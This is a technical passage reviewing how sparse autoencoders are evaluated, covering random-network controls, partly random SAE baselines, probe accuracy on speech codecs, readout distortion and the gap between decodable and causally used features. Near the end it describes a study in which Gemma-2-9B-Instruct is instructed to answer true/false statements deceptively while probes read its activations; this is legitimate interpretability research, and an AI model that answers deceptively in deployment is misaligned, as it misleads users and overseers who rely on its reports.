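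Loss recovered is not useful for evaluating SAEs on a randomly initialised transformer, because the network predicts text very badly with or without the SAE's reconstruction, so there is no performance to recover.

### Why latents on a random network are easy to explain

A randomly initialised transformer still receives real text. Each token has its own fixed vector, and each layer adds its output to a running total that starts with that vector, so even deep in the network, activations depend heavily on the current token. An SAE can have a latent for "Paris", and a language model can easily explain when that latent is active.

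This may also be why the gap narrows with size. The SAE for Pythia-70M has 64 × 512 = 32,768 latents, fewer than the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary, while the one for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144, about five per token. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that scores rise with model size in every version except the control because latents in larger SAEs can be more specific, which makes them easier to recognise from a description.

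To check how specific the latents were, they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If p_t is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t, in the examples that activate it most, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ_t p_t ln p_t

A latent that activates only on "Paris" has H = 0, and one that activates equally on eight different tokens has H = ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, H rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random networks, H was generally lower and didn't rise with depth. The fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

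Heap and colleagues propose two more general explanations. One is that text already has sparse structure and that random layers preserve it. Suppose an input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths, the columns of D are the feature directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The directions have changed, but the feature strengths z are as sparse as before, so an SAE has much the same problem to solve.

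The other explanation is that random layers create sparse structure of their own. To test this, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial data before and after passing it through an untrained two-layer network. Before the data passed through the network, SAEs needed far less activity to reconstruct sparse data than Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. Afterwards, the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the network's output is fairly sparse whatever the input. Heap and colleagues do not determine which explanation matters more in full-sized transformers.

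### Explained variance before and after training

More recently, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found the same pattern in reconstruction. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, they trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of each layer of Pythia-70M. The SAEs explained 80 to 90 percent of the variance for nearly every part of the trained model, and about the same share for the step-0 version, before any training. The authors conclude that training gives the activations a structure better suited to producing language, but doesn't make them more regular.

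They support this by calculating what an SAE could achieve if the untrained model's activations were pure Gaussian noise. For 512 dimensions and 32 active latents, they put the limit at about 6.35 percent of the variance. This is too low, because an SAE can keep whichever 32 of the 512 entries are largest, and those entries hold a disproportionate share of the variance. An SAE with 1,024 latents, one for the positive values of each entry and one for the negative values, would explain about 32 percent. That is still far below 80 percent, so they are right that the untrained model's activations are far from pure noise.

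The repetition of common tokens is probably the reason here too. The embeddings of an untrained model are Gaussian, but there are only 50,304 of them, and a small number of common tokens make up most of any text. In Pythia, the first layer's MLP output depends only on the current token, so an SAE that memorised the vectors for common tokens would reconstruct most of it. Heap and colleagues' control gives every occurrence of a token fresh noise, which is close to the case that Solinsky and Pakhomov calculated, and the SAEs did reconstruct much less there.

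This result is strong evidence on the question of accuracy, because explained variance hardly changes over training, while the model goes from being unable to predict text to predicting it as well as it ever will. However, the result comes from only one small model, and Solinsky and Pakhomov measured the trained model's explained variance on sentences from the SAEs' own training data.

High explained variance didn't guarantee useful latents in the trained model either. The SAEs for the query and key vectors, which determine which earlier tokens an attention head draws on, explained an especially large share of the variance. Solinsky and Pakhomov switched off the latents of one of these SAEs one at a time to see whether this weakened a connection the model uses to match verbs with their subjects. Switching off a latent cut the connection by more than half for about 11.0 percent of the latents,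 compared with 11.6 percent of random directions.

### Where trained models do score higher

In their March 2025 update to SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs on the final version of Pythia-1B with SAEs on a randomly initialised version. SAEs on the trained model scored significantly higher on most measures, with the exception of targeted probe perturbation, the test that switches off the latents for one class.

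Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading too much into these comparisons, because they designed most of the measures to compare SAEs on the same model. Probes on the random model start from a much lower accuracy, and the perturbation score measures only the change in accuracy. Suppose switching off latents lowers a probe's accuracy from 95 to 85 percent on the trained model and from 70 to 60 percent on the random one. Both drops count as 10 points. But if guessing gives 50 percent, the probe on the trained model has lost less than a quarter of its advantage over guessing, while the probe on the random model has lost half.

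The same warning applies to the measures on which the trained model scored better. An SAE may decompose a random network's activations well and still do badly on sparse probing, because the activations contain little information about the labelled concepts. Dividing the SAE's probing accuracy by that of a probe on the full activations, after subtracting chance accuracy from both, would distinguish a poor decomposition from a poor representation.

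The results from SAEBench and from Heap and colleagues can both be right, because SAEBench includes tests that use labelled concepts, which a random network has not learned. Karvonen and colleagues' random model also appears to correspond to the step-0 version, which resembled the trained model least in Heap and colleagues' experiment.

Anthropic's researchers had also found, in earlier work, that automated interpretability scores were clearly higher for a trained one-layer transformer than for a random one, and another team had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues consider the one-layer result consistent with their own finding for small models. They think chess differs from language because its useful concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't be rare, so sparse structure in the input doesn't correspond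 to meaning.

### SAEs tested on known features

The experiments on random networks vary the network but keep the SAE's training the same. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the network and changed the SAE's training, to test whether an SAE can score well without finding the network's features. They started with artificial activations, for which the true features are known.

Each activation had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 features out of 3,200, each with a random direction. The SAEs matched the data, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues tested TopK and three other designs: BatchTopK (which selects the largest scores across a batch of inputs rather than for each input separately), JumpReLU (which learns a threshold for each latent) and Matryoshka.

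When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent of them. The three other designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found 3. A feature counted as found if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

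These percentages make the second failure look worse than it is, because recovery counts every feature equally while explained variance gives more weight to common ones. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all feature activations, and the most common 43 percent account for nearly 99 percent. An SAE can therefore explain much of the variance by finding only the common features. But feature frequency can't explain the result when all features are equally common, where an SAE that had found essentially none of them still explained two-thirds of the variance. With 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, there are many ways to combine 20 of them into a decent approximation of any activation.

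TopK's advantage is mildly reassuring, since Colin and colleagues, Gorton and Lewis, and Heap and colleagues all used it. It also did better on a separate benchmark with correlated features. But both tests use artificial data, and the features in a real network may not be independent directions of this kind.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then tested SAEs on real activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds whose training was restricted. In a frozen-decoder SAE, the latents' directions stay fixed at random values. In a frozen-encoder SAE, the weights that determine when each latent activates stay fixed at random values, but the latent's threshold can change. In a soft-frozen SAE, each latent's direction can change, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.

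The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can make the model output Japan as Paris's country without also changing its output for the language spoken in Paris.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
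| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's main claim is that its baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the trained SAEs on every measure. Across all models and layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20.

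Still, partly random SAEs score nearly as well as fully trained ones. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so the SAE with a frozen decoder retains nearly nine-tenths of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Chanin found that even a random projection with the same sparsity as an SAE scores about 0.74 on SAEBench's sparse probing. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one is likely to correlate with almost any label.

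The causal editing test also has a high floor. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and a probing accuracy of 0.500, but it still scored 0.485 on causal editing, against 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The score averages whether the edit changes the intended fact and whether it leaves other facts alone, so an SAE that changes nothing can presumably score about 0.5. Similar causal editing scores for two SAEs on that model are therefore weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

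The soft-frozen SAE came closest to the trained one overall, with an interpretability score of 0.88, but it is also the least random of the three. Korznikov and colleagues argue that its latents can't align with the model's features, because the chance that a given feature lies within 0.8 of any random starting direction is about 1 in 10^315. That is true of close alignment. But two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a latent that starts at direction r can move toward any feature f and end at

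d = 0.8 r + 0.6 f

A decoder direction in a soft-frozen SAE can keep the required cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have about 0.6 with a feature, whereas two random directions would typically have about 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines when a latent activates, which is what automated interpretability evaluates. A soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a lot about the model's features.

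When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, the most a latent could gain in any new direction fell to about 0.31. Explained variance dropped to 0.691, while probing and causal editing fell less, to 0.637 and 0.681. The frozen encoder is the harshest test for interpretability because its latents activate according to random weights. Only about 30 percent of them scored above 0.7, a much worse result than the others achieved.

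### Whether accuracy is irrelevant or the scores are faulty

The finding that random networks score about as well as trained ones has two possible explanations. Accuracy may not matter for decomposability, and an SAE may decompose a random network just as well as a trained one. Or trained networks may be easier to decompose in a way that people care about but the scores don't measure.

Whether decomposability requires task skill seems to depend on the measure. There is no reason to doubt the reconstruction scores. Activations in an untrained Pythia are easy to rebuild from a few latents because text is made of recurring tokens, so by this measure a network needs no task skill to be decomposable. The intelligibility scores are at fault, or at least incomplete. A latent for the word "Paris" deserves its high score, but it would not help anyone learn what the network had learned. Results from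 frozen SAEs also suggest that scores are incomplete, since probing and causal editing scores can stay fairly high when the SAE has learned much less.

A simple check would compare each SAE with a lookup table that replaces every activation with the average activation for the current token. Only the variance that the SAE explains beyond this table can reflect anything the network does with context. If trained and random networks still scored alike after this correction, that would be good evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. If the trained network scored higher, the ordinary scores would have mostly reflected the text. Interpretability scores could be corrected in a similar way by counting only latents that respond to many different tokens.

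SAEs can also be tested against human labels, if such tests can distinguish a real decomposition from a random one. Klotz and colleagues checked this for image models by comparing trained SAEs on CLIP with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Their matching score measures how well the activity of up to three latents, chosen for each labelled attribute, agrees with the labels. Their perturbation score is from the test using pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For the untrained SAE and for random activations, the matching score was clearly lower and the perturbation score was nearly zero. The MonoSemanticity Score hardly changed, and a measure of whether the SAE keeps similar images close together was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

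This makes the MonoSemanticity Score a doubtful basis for comparing networks by accuracy, at least when it is averaged over a whole SAE, which Klotz and colleagues note it wasn't designed for. But their controls randomise the SAE or the activations, not the network. The missing experiment is to train SAEs on a randomly initialised CLIP and apply the perturbation score. If the random network passed, that would be strong evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because the test requires latents to follow a specific visual property.

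Causal tests would separate trained from random networks most sharply. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a latent in trained Pythia-70M that marks plural nouns. When they lowered it on "dogs" to its value on "dog", the model shifted toward singular verbs. An untrained model has no grammar or other skill for a latent to control, so it would fail such a test however cleanly an SAE decomposed its activations. Causal tests therefore can't fairly settle whether accuracy predicts decomposability.

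Partly trained networks would avoid this problem, because they have some skill to explain. Pythia's developers have published checkpoints from throughout training, so a researcher could train SAEs on a dozen of them and plot each SAE score, corrected for token identity, against the model's loss on text. A score that rises steadily as the loss falls would support a link with accuracy. A score that jumps early and then stays flat would only distinguish networks that have learned something from those that have learned nothing, and would not help in choosing between two good models.

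## Accuracy measured on the sparse code itself

The experiments on vision transformers, ResNets and language models mostly compare an SAE's scores with an accuracy measured without the SAE. Researchers can also train a linear probe on the SAE's latents and measure the probe's accuracy. That accuracy depends directly on how the SAE encodes the activations, so it is more likely to reflect decomposability.

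### Three scores called accuracy

Suppose a network names the right breed for 80 percent of dog photographs. A linear probe on its sixth layer gets 70 percent, and a probe on the latents of an SAE for that layer gets 62 percent. The 80 percent measures the whole network, whose later layers can make up for a badly organised sixth layer. The 70 percent measures how well weighted sums of the layer's activations can separate the breeds. The 62 percent measures how well weighted sums can still separate them after the SAE has reduced each activation vector to, say, 32 active latents.

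The drop from 70 to 62 is evidence about decomposability because only the SAE changes, while the photographs, labels, layer and type of classifier stay the same. If the sixth layer spread breed information thinly over hundreds of directions, 32 latents would probably lose more of it. Loss recovered also measures what an SAE keeps, but it uses the network's own later layers, which can't adapt to the reconstruction as a new probe can.

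A researcher can train the last probe on either the latents or the reconstruction, and the choice matters. A probe with weights w reads the reconstruction x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre as

w · x̂ = (W_decᵀ w) · z + w · b_pre

A probe on the latents can match any probe with weights w on the reconstruction by using the weights W_decᵀ w. The reverse isn't true, because there are more latents than dimensions. Because the encoder is nonlinear, a probe on the latents can also beat a probe on the original activations.

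### Accents in speech codecs

A neural audio codec compresses speech into a short stream of codes and rebuilds the sound from them. In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) used the drop in accuracy between probes to compare four codecs. EnCodec and DAC mostly represent acoustic properties. SpeechTokenizer and Mimi are also trained to imitate other speech models, which makes their representations more phonetic.

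For each recording, the researchers averaged a codec's vectors over time and trained a classifier on the result to tell American from British accents. Its score, F1_ref, is the reference. They then trained TopK SAEs on the same averaged vectors, and a second classifier on the latents. The drop is

ΔF1 = F1_latents − F1_ref

F1 combines precision, the share of a classifier's answers for an accent that are right, with recall, the share of that accent's speakers it finds. The researchers averaged F1 over the two accents because 70 percent of the test recordings are American. They argue that a ΔF1 closer to zero implies higher interpretability, but a higher F1 doesn't, because some codecs hold more information about accents.

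Each SAE had 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as many latents as its codec's vector has dimensions, and the number of active latents was 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent of that width. The table shows results for the sparsest setting, averaged over the four SAE sizes. EnCodec appears at three bitrates, in kilobits per second (kbps).

| Codec | Width | Active latents | Reference F1 (%) | Average ΔF1 (points) | F1 on latents (%) |
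|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechTokenizer | 1,024 | 52 | 92.4 | −5.5 | 87.0 |
| Mimi | 512 | 26 | 88.8 | −8.2 | 80.6 |
| EnCodec, 1.5 kbps | 128 | 7 | 81.1 | −8.2 | 72.9 |
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 128 | 7 | 80.2 | −18.2 | 62.0 |
| EnCodec, 12 kbps | 128 | 7 | 80.2 | −18.4 | 61.7 |
| DAC | 1,024 | 52 | 79.7 | −6.4 | 73.3 |

DAC ranks last by reference score but had the smallest drop in 13 of the 16 SAE settings. Only one of those 13 was at the sparsest level, where SpeechTokenizer usually had a smaller drop. On a second task, telling American accents from those outside North America and the British Isles, SpeechTokenizer had both the highest reference score, 76.0 percent, and the smallest drop in 14 of 16 settings.

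The three EnCodec versions come closest to a matched comparison, with the same width, the same SAE settings and reference scores within a point of each other. At the sparsest setting, 7 active latents, the 6 and 12 kbps versions lost more than twice as much accuracy as the 1.5 kbps version. With 13 active latents, the average drops were 3.7 points at 1.5 kbps, 8.8 at 6 kbps and 10.7 at 12 kbps. Wang and colleagues suggest that the low-bitrate version may be easier to decompose because it builds its vectors from fewer codebooks (lists of standard vectors). So networks whose activations support almost equally accurate probes can lose very different amounts of accuracy when the probes use the SAE's latents instead.

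Comparisons between codecs are less reliable. DAC's SAE has 52 active latents and EnCodec's has 7, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may affect the results for narrow codecs. At the least sparse setting, DAC's SAE has 512 active latents, far too many for a person to read. DAC's drop in accuracy ranged from 3.4 to 9.5 points over the four SAE sizes, with no clear trend, so a gap of a few points between codecs may be noise.

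Codecs with low reference scores also have less accuracy to lose. Random guessing would score about 48 percent on the American–British task, so DAC's probe beats it by 32 points and Mimi's by 41. At the sparsest setting, DAC and Mimi each lose about 20 percent of that margin, although DAC loses fewer points. SpeechTokenizer loses 12 percent of its margin.

### A small drop without readable latents

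Wang and colleagues also tested which part of the sparse code contains information about accent. They gave one classifier only the identities of the active latents, and another only the strengths, sorted from largest to smallest with no record of which latents they came from.

For SpeechTokenizer at the sparsest setting, accuracy dropped by 6.8 to 7.2 points with the latents' identities alone and by 24 to 29 points with their strengths alone. For DAC, accuracy dropped by 10 to 12 points with identities alone and by 3 to 5 points with strengths alone. DAC's strengths alone gave higher accuracy than the full latents at three of the four SAE sizes.

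This weakens the case for calling DAC one of the most interpretable codecs. If a sorted list of strengths is enough to identify an accent, the small drop is no evidence that any latent represents a British vowel or an American "r". The strengths might reflect something else about the recordings, which come from 11 different datasets. SpeechTokenizer's small drop is better evidence of interpretability, because its classifier depends on which latents are active, and a person could try to name those.

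Small drops in accuracy can also fail to distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. When Chanin tested SAEs on artificial activations, probes on 16 latents detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy for almost every trained SAE, but the average similarity between the SAEs' directions and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares two SAEs for Pythia-160M, one of which has better reconstruction. Probes on all their latents had average accuracies of 93.71 and 93.69 percent over eight tasks.

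The same may be true of image models. Filus and Pokuciński trained probes to sort photographs into 100 classes, using either the models' activations or the latents of their SAEs. Accuracy was above 90 percent in every case for BLIP and in 18 of 19 for DINOv3, even though the SAEs' settings varied widely. Accuracy was lowest for CLIP and its SAEs.

### Why squared error doesn't protect a readout

A drop in accuracy on accents is weak evidence about other properties. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that probes on the latents of several audio models, including EnCodec, identified pitch with 75 to 87 percent accuracy but timbre with only 17 to 46 percent. Without a probe on the original activations for comparison, such scores can't show whether an SAE lost the timbre information or the model never made it easy to read.

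Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, avoids choosing a property by comparing probes for every possible labelling of a set of inputs. Let X be a matrix with the activations for n inputs as its rows. Ridge regression fits a linear probe with a penalty λ on large weights. Its predictions for any list of labels y are K_X y, where

K_X = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

The matrix K_X doesn't depend on the labels. Comparing it with K_X̂, the same matrix computed from the SAE's reconstruction, therefore covers all labellings at once. Deshpande measures readout distortion as

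‖K_X − K_X̂‖² / ‖K_X‖²

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries.

Squared error alone doesn't determine how much an SAE changes a probe's predictions. Suppose two inputs have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). SAE A reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and SAE B as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Both use one latent per input and have a total squared error of 0.25. With λ = 0.5, a probe trained on the original activations to output 1 for the first input and 0 for the second predicts 0.5 for the first input. A probe retrained on the reconstructions predicts 0.69 for that input with SAE A and 0.5 with SAE B. If the labels are swapped, SAE A preserves the prediction for the second input and SAE B distorts it.

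More generally, let σ² be the sum of the squared activations along one direction. If an SAE drops that direction, the squared error grows by σ², but the readout distortion (before division by ‖K_X‖²) grows by only

(σ² / (σ² + nλ))²

which never exceeds 1. If σ² is 100nλ for one direction and 4nλ for another, dropping the stronger one costs 25 times as much squared error but only about 1.5 times as much distortion. An SAE trained on squared error will therefore readily sacrifice a weak direction that a probe reads quite well. The rescaled two-input model was an extreme case, since its SAE explained nearly all the variance and lost the only input that determined the label.

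Deshpande adds the readout distortion to the usual loss, with a small weight. The loss still needs squared error because K_X doesn't change if the SAE rotates all the activations, but such a rotation would badly disrupt the network's next layer. Weighting all labellings equally still favours strong directions over weak ones, so protecting a weak direction requires giving more weight to labels that depend on it. On artificial data with a group of weak features, this reduced the median distortion for labels based on those features by 25 percent, without worsening reconstruction.

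Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 Small, each SAE with 16,384 latents and about 32 active per token. Each pair had one ordinary SAE and one with the added term, which gave equal weight to all labellings. The last row of the table comes from a single pair trained on Pythia-160M. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a positive example above a negative one.

| Measure | Change with the added term |
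|---|---|
| Readout distortion | 10.6 to 11.4% lower |
| Squared error | 0.1 to 0.3% lower |
| Change in GPT-2's predictions on web text when the reconstruction is spliced in | 1.0 to 2.6% smaller |
| Accuracy on indirect object identification with the reconstruction spliced in | 0.9 to 2.4 points lower |
| AUROC of probes limited to 5 latents | 0.004 lower |

Two SAEs with nearly the same error and sparsity can thus differ by a tenth in how well they preserve linear readouts. The new SAE was clearly better on about 68 percent of random labellings and clearly worse on about 9 percent. But it didn't improve GPT-2's ability to pick the right name, or make it easier to find concepts in a few latents. The distortion compares predictions for the same 128 tokens that each probe was fitted to, so it doesn't measure whether the probes would work on new text.

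### When the reference probe misleads

A drop in accuracy is only as meaningful as the reference probe it is measured against. Superposition can make a linear probe fail even on features that the network represents as directions. In the five-spoked wheel, five features share two dimensions. Suppose each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation is w_1 when only feature 1 is present, −0.62 w_1 when features 1, 3 and 4 are present, and 0.62 w_1 when only features 2 and 5 are present. The third point, where feature 1 is absent, lies on the line between the two where it is present, so no linear probe can classify all three correctly.

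Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, estimate how much this matters in large networks. To recover a million concepts with 100 active at a time, a nonlinear method that exploits sparsity needs roughly 920 dimensions and a linear method needs about 20,000, ignoring constant factors. A typical language model has about 4,000 dimensions, which falls between the two. In such a network the reference score could be too low, so a small drop, or even a gain, might reflect a weak reference probe more than a good decomposition.

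The opposite error is to read too much into a high reference score. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, show that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough network with random weights. They therefore also measured reverse predictivity, the share of the activations' variance that the property explains.

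In a simulation with two hidden variables, linear probes recovered the variables almost perfectly from every network tested, each with 1,024 units. But the variables explained only about 20 percent of the variance in a random network's activations. In a network trained to report them, they explained 78 percent without weight decay and 99 percent with it. Probe accuracy therefore did not show how much of the representation the variables took up.

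The same gap between probe accuracy and explained variance appears in DINOv3. On artificial scenes of people and animals, a probe on the medium-sized version predicted the figures' positions with an R² of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18 percent of the variance, compared with 2 percent in a randomly initialised copy. From the smallest DINOv3 tested to the largest, the probe's R² rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of variance that the positions explained fell from 26 to 17 percent.

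This affects how to interpret a drop, because an SAE trained on squared error favors whatever has the most variance. It could lose more information about positions in the larger DINOv3 because they account for less of the variance there, even if both versions represent them equally cleanly. Reporting the share of variance beside each drop would help show whether low variance or a less clean representation caused it. Low reverse predictivity doesn't prove that a representation is poor, because, as Kutluozen and colleagues point out, it undervalues features that are rare, in superposition or encoded along a curve. They conclude that an accurate probe is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation.

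### Readable information and information the model uses

Even a well-chosen probe may rely on latents that hardly affect what the network does. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separates true from false statements in the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe ranks a true statement above a false one 98 percent of the time.

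The researchers used an existing SAE with 16,384 latents to split the probe into parts. If latent i has activation f_i and direction d_i, the probe's output is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ_i f_i (w · d_i)

where h is the activation vector and w the probe's weights. They ranked latents by the size of w · d_i, which is how strongly the probe weights them. They also ranked them by how much a small change in each latent would shift the model between "True" and "False". The top 16 on the two lists had two latents in common, and the top 200 had 22.

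They then switched off 16 latents at a time, and counted how often the model changed its answer.

| Latents switched off | Answers changed (%) | Relative change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by probe weight and activation together | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| High on both lists | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Highest by probe weight | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest by effect of a small change | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

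The latents with the largest probe weights moved the probe's output three times as much as the latents high on both lists, but changed only half as many answers. An SAE could therefore preserve a probe's score well and still poorly represent the latents that matter to the model's behaviour. The probe's direction did matter to the model's answers, since removing it entirely from the activations changed 18.1 percent of them. The problem was that ranking latents by probe weight ignored how strongly they activate. These results come from one model, one layer and one task, so the gap may well differ elsewhere.

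Tiwari and colleagues also considered a logistic regression probe, the kind of classifier used in the codec study, but left it out of their main analysis. Its accuracy on the training statements stayed between 98 and 100 percent whatever the penalty on its weights. But under the strongest penalty, only about 4 of the 30 latents it relied on most were also in the top 30 of the probe without a penalty.
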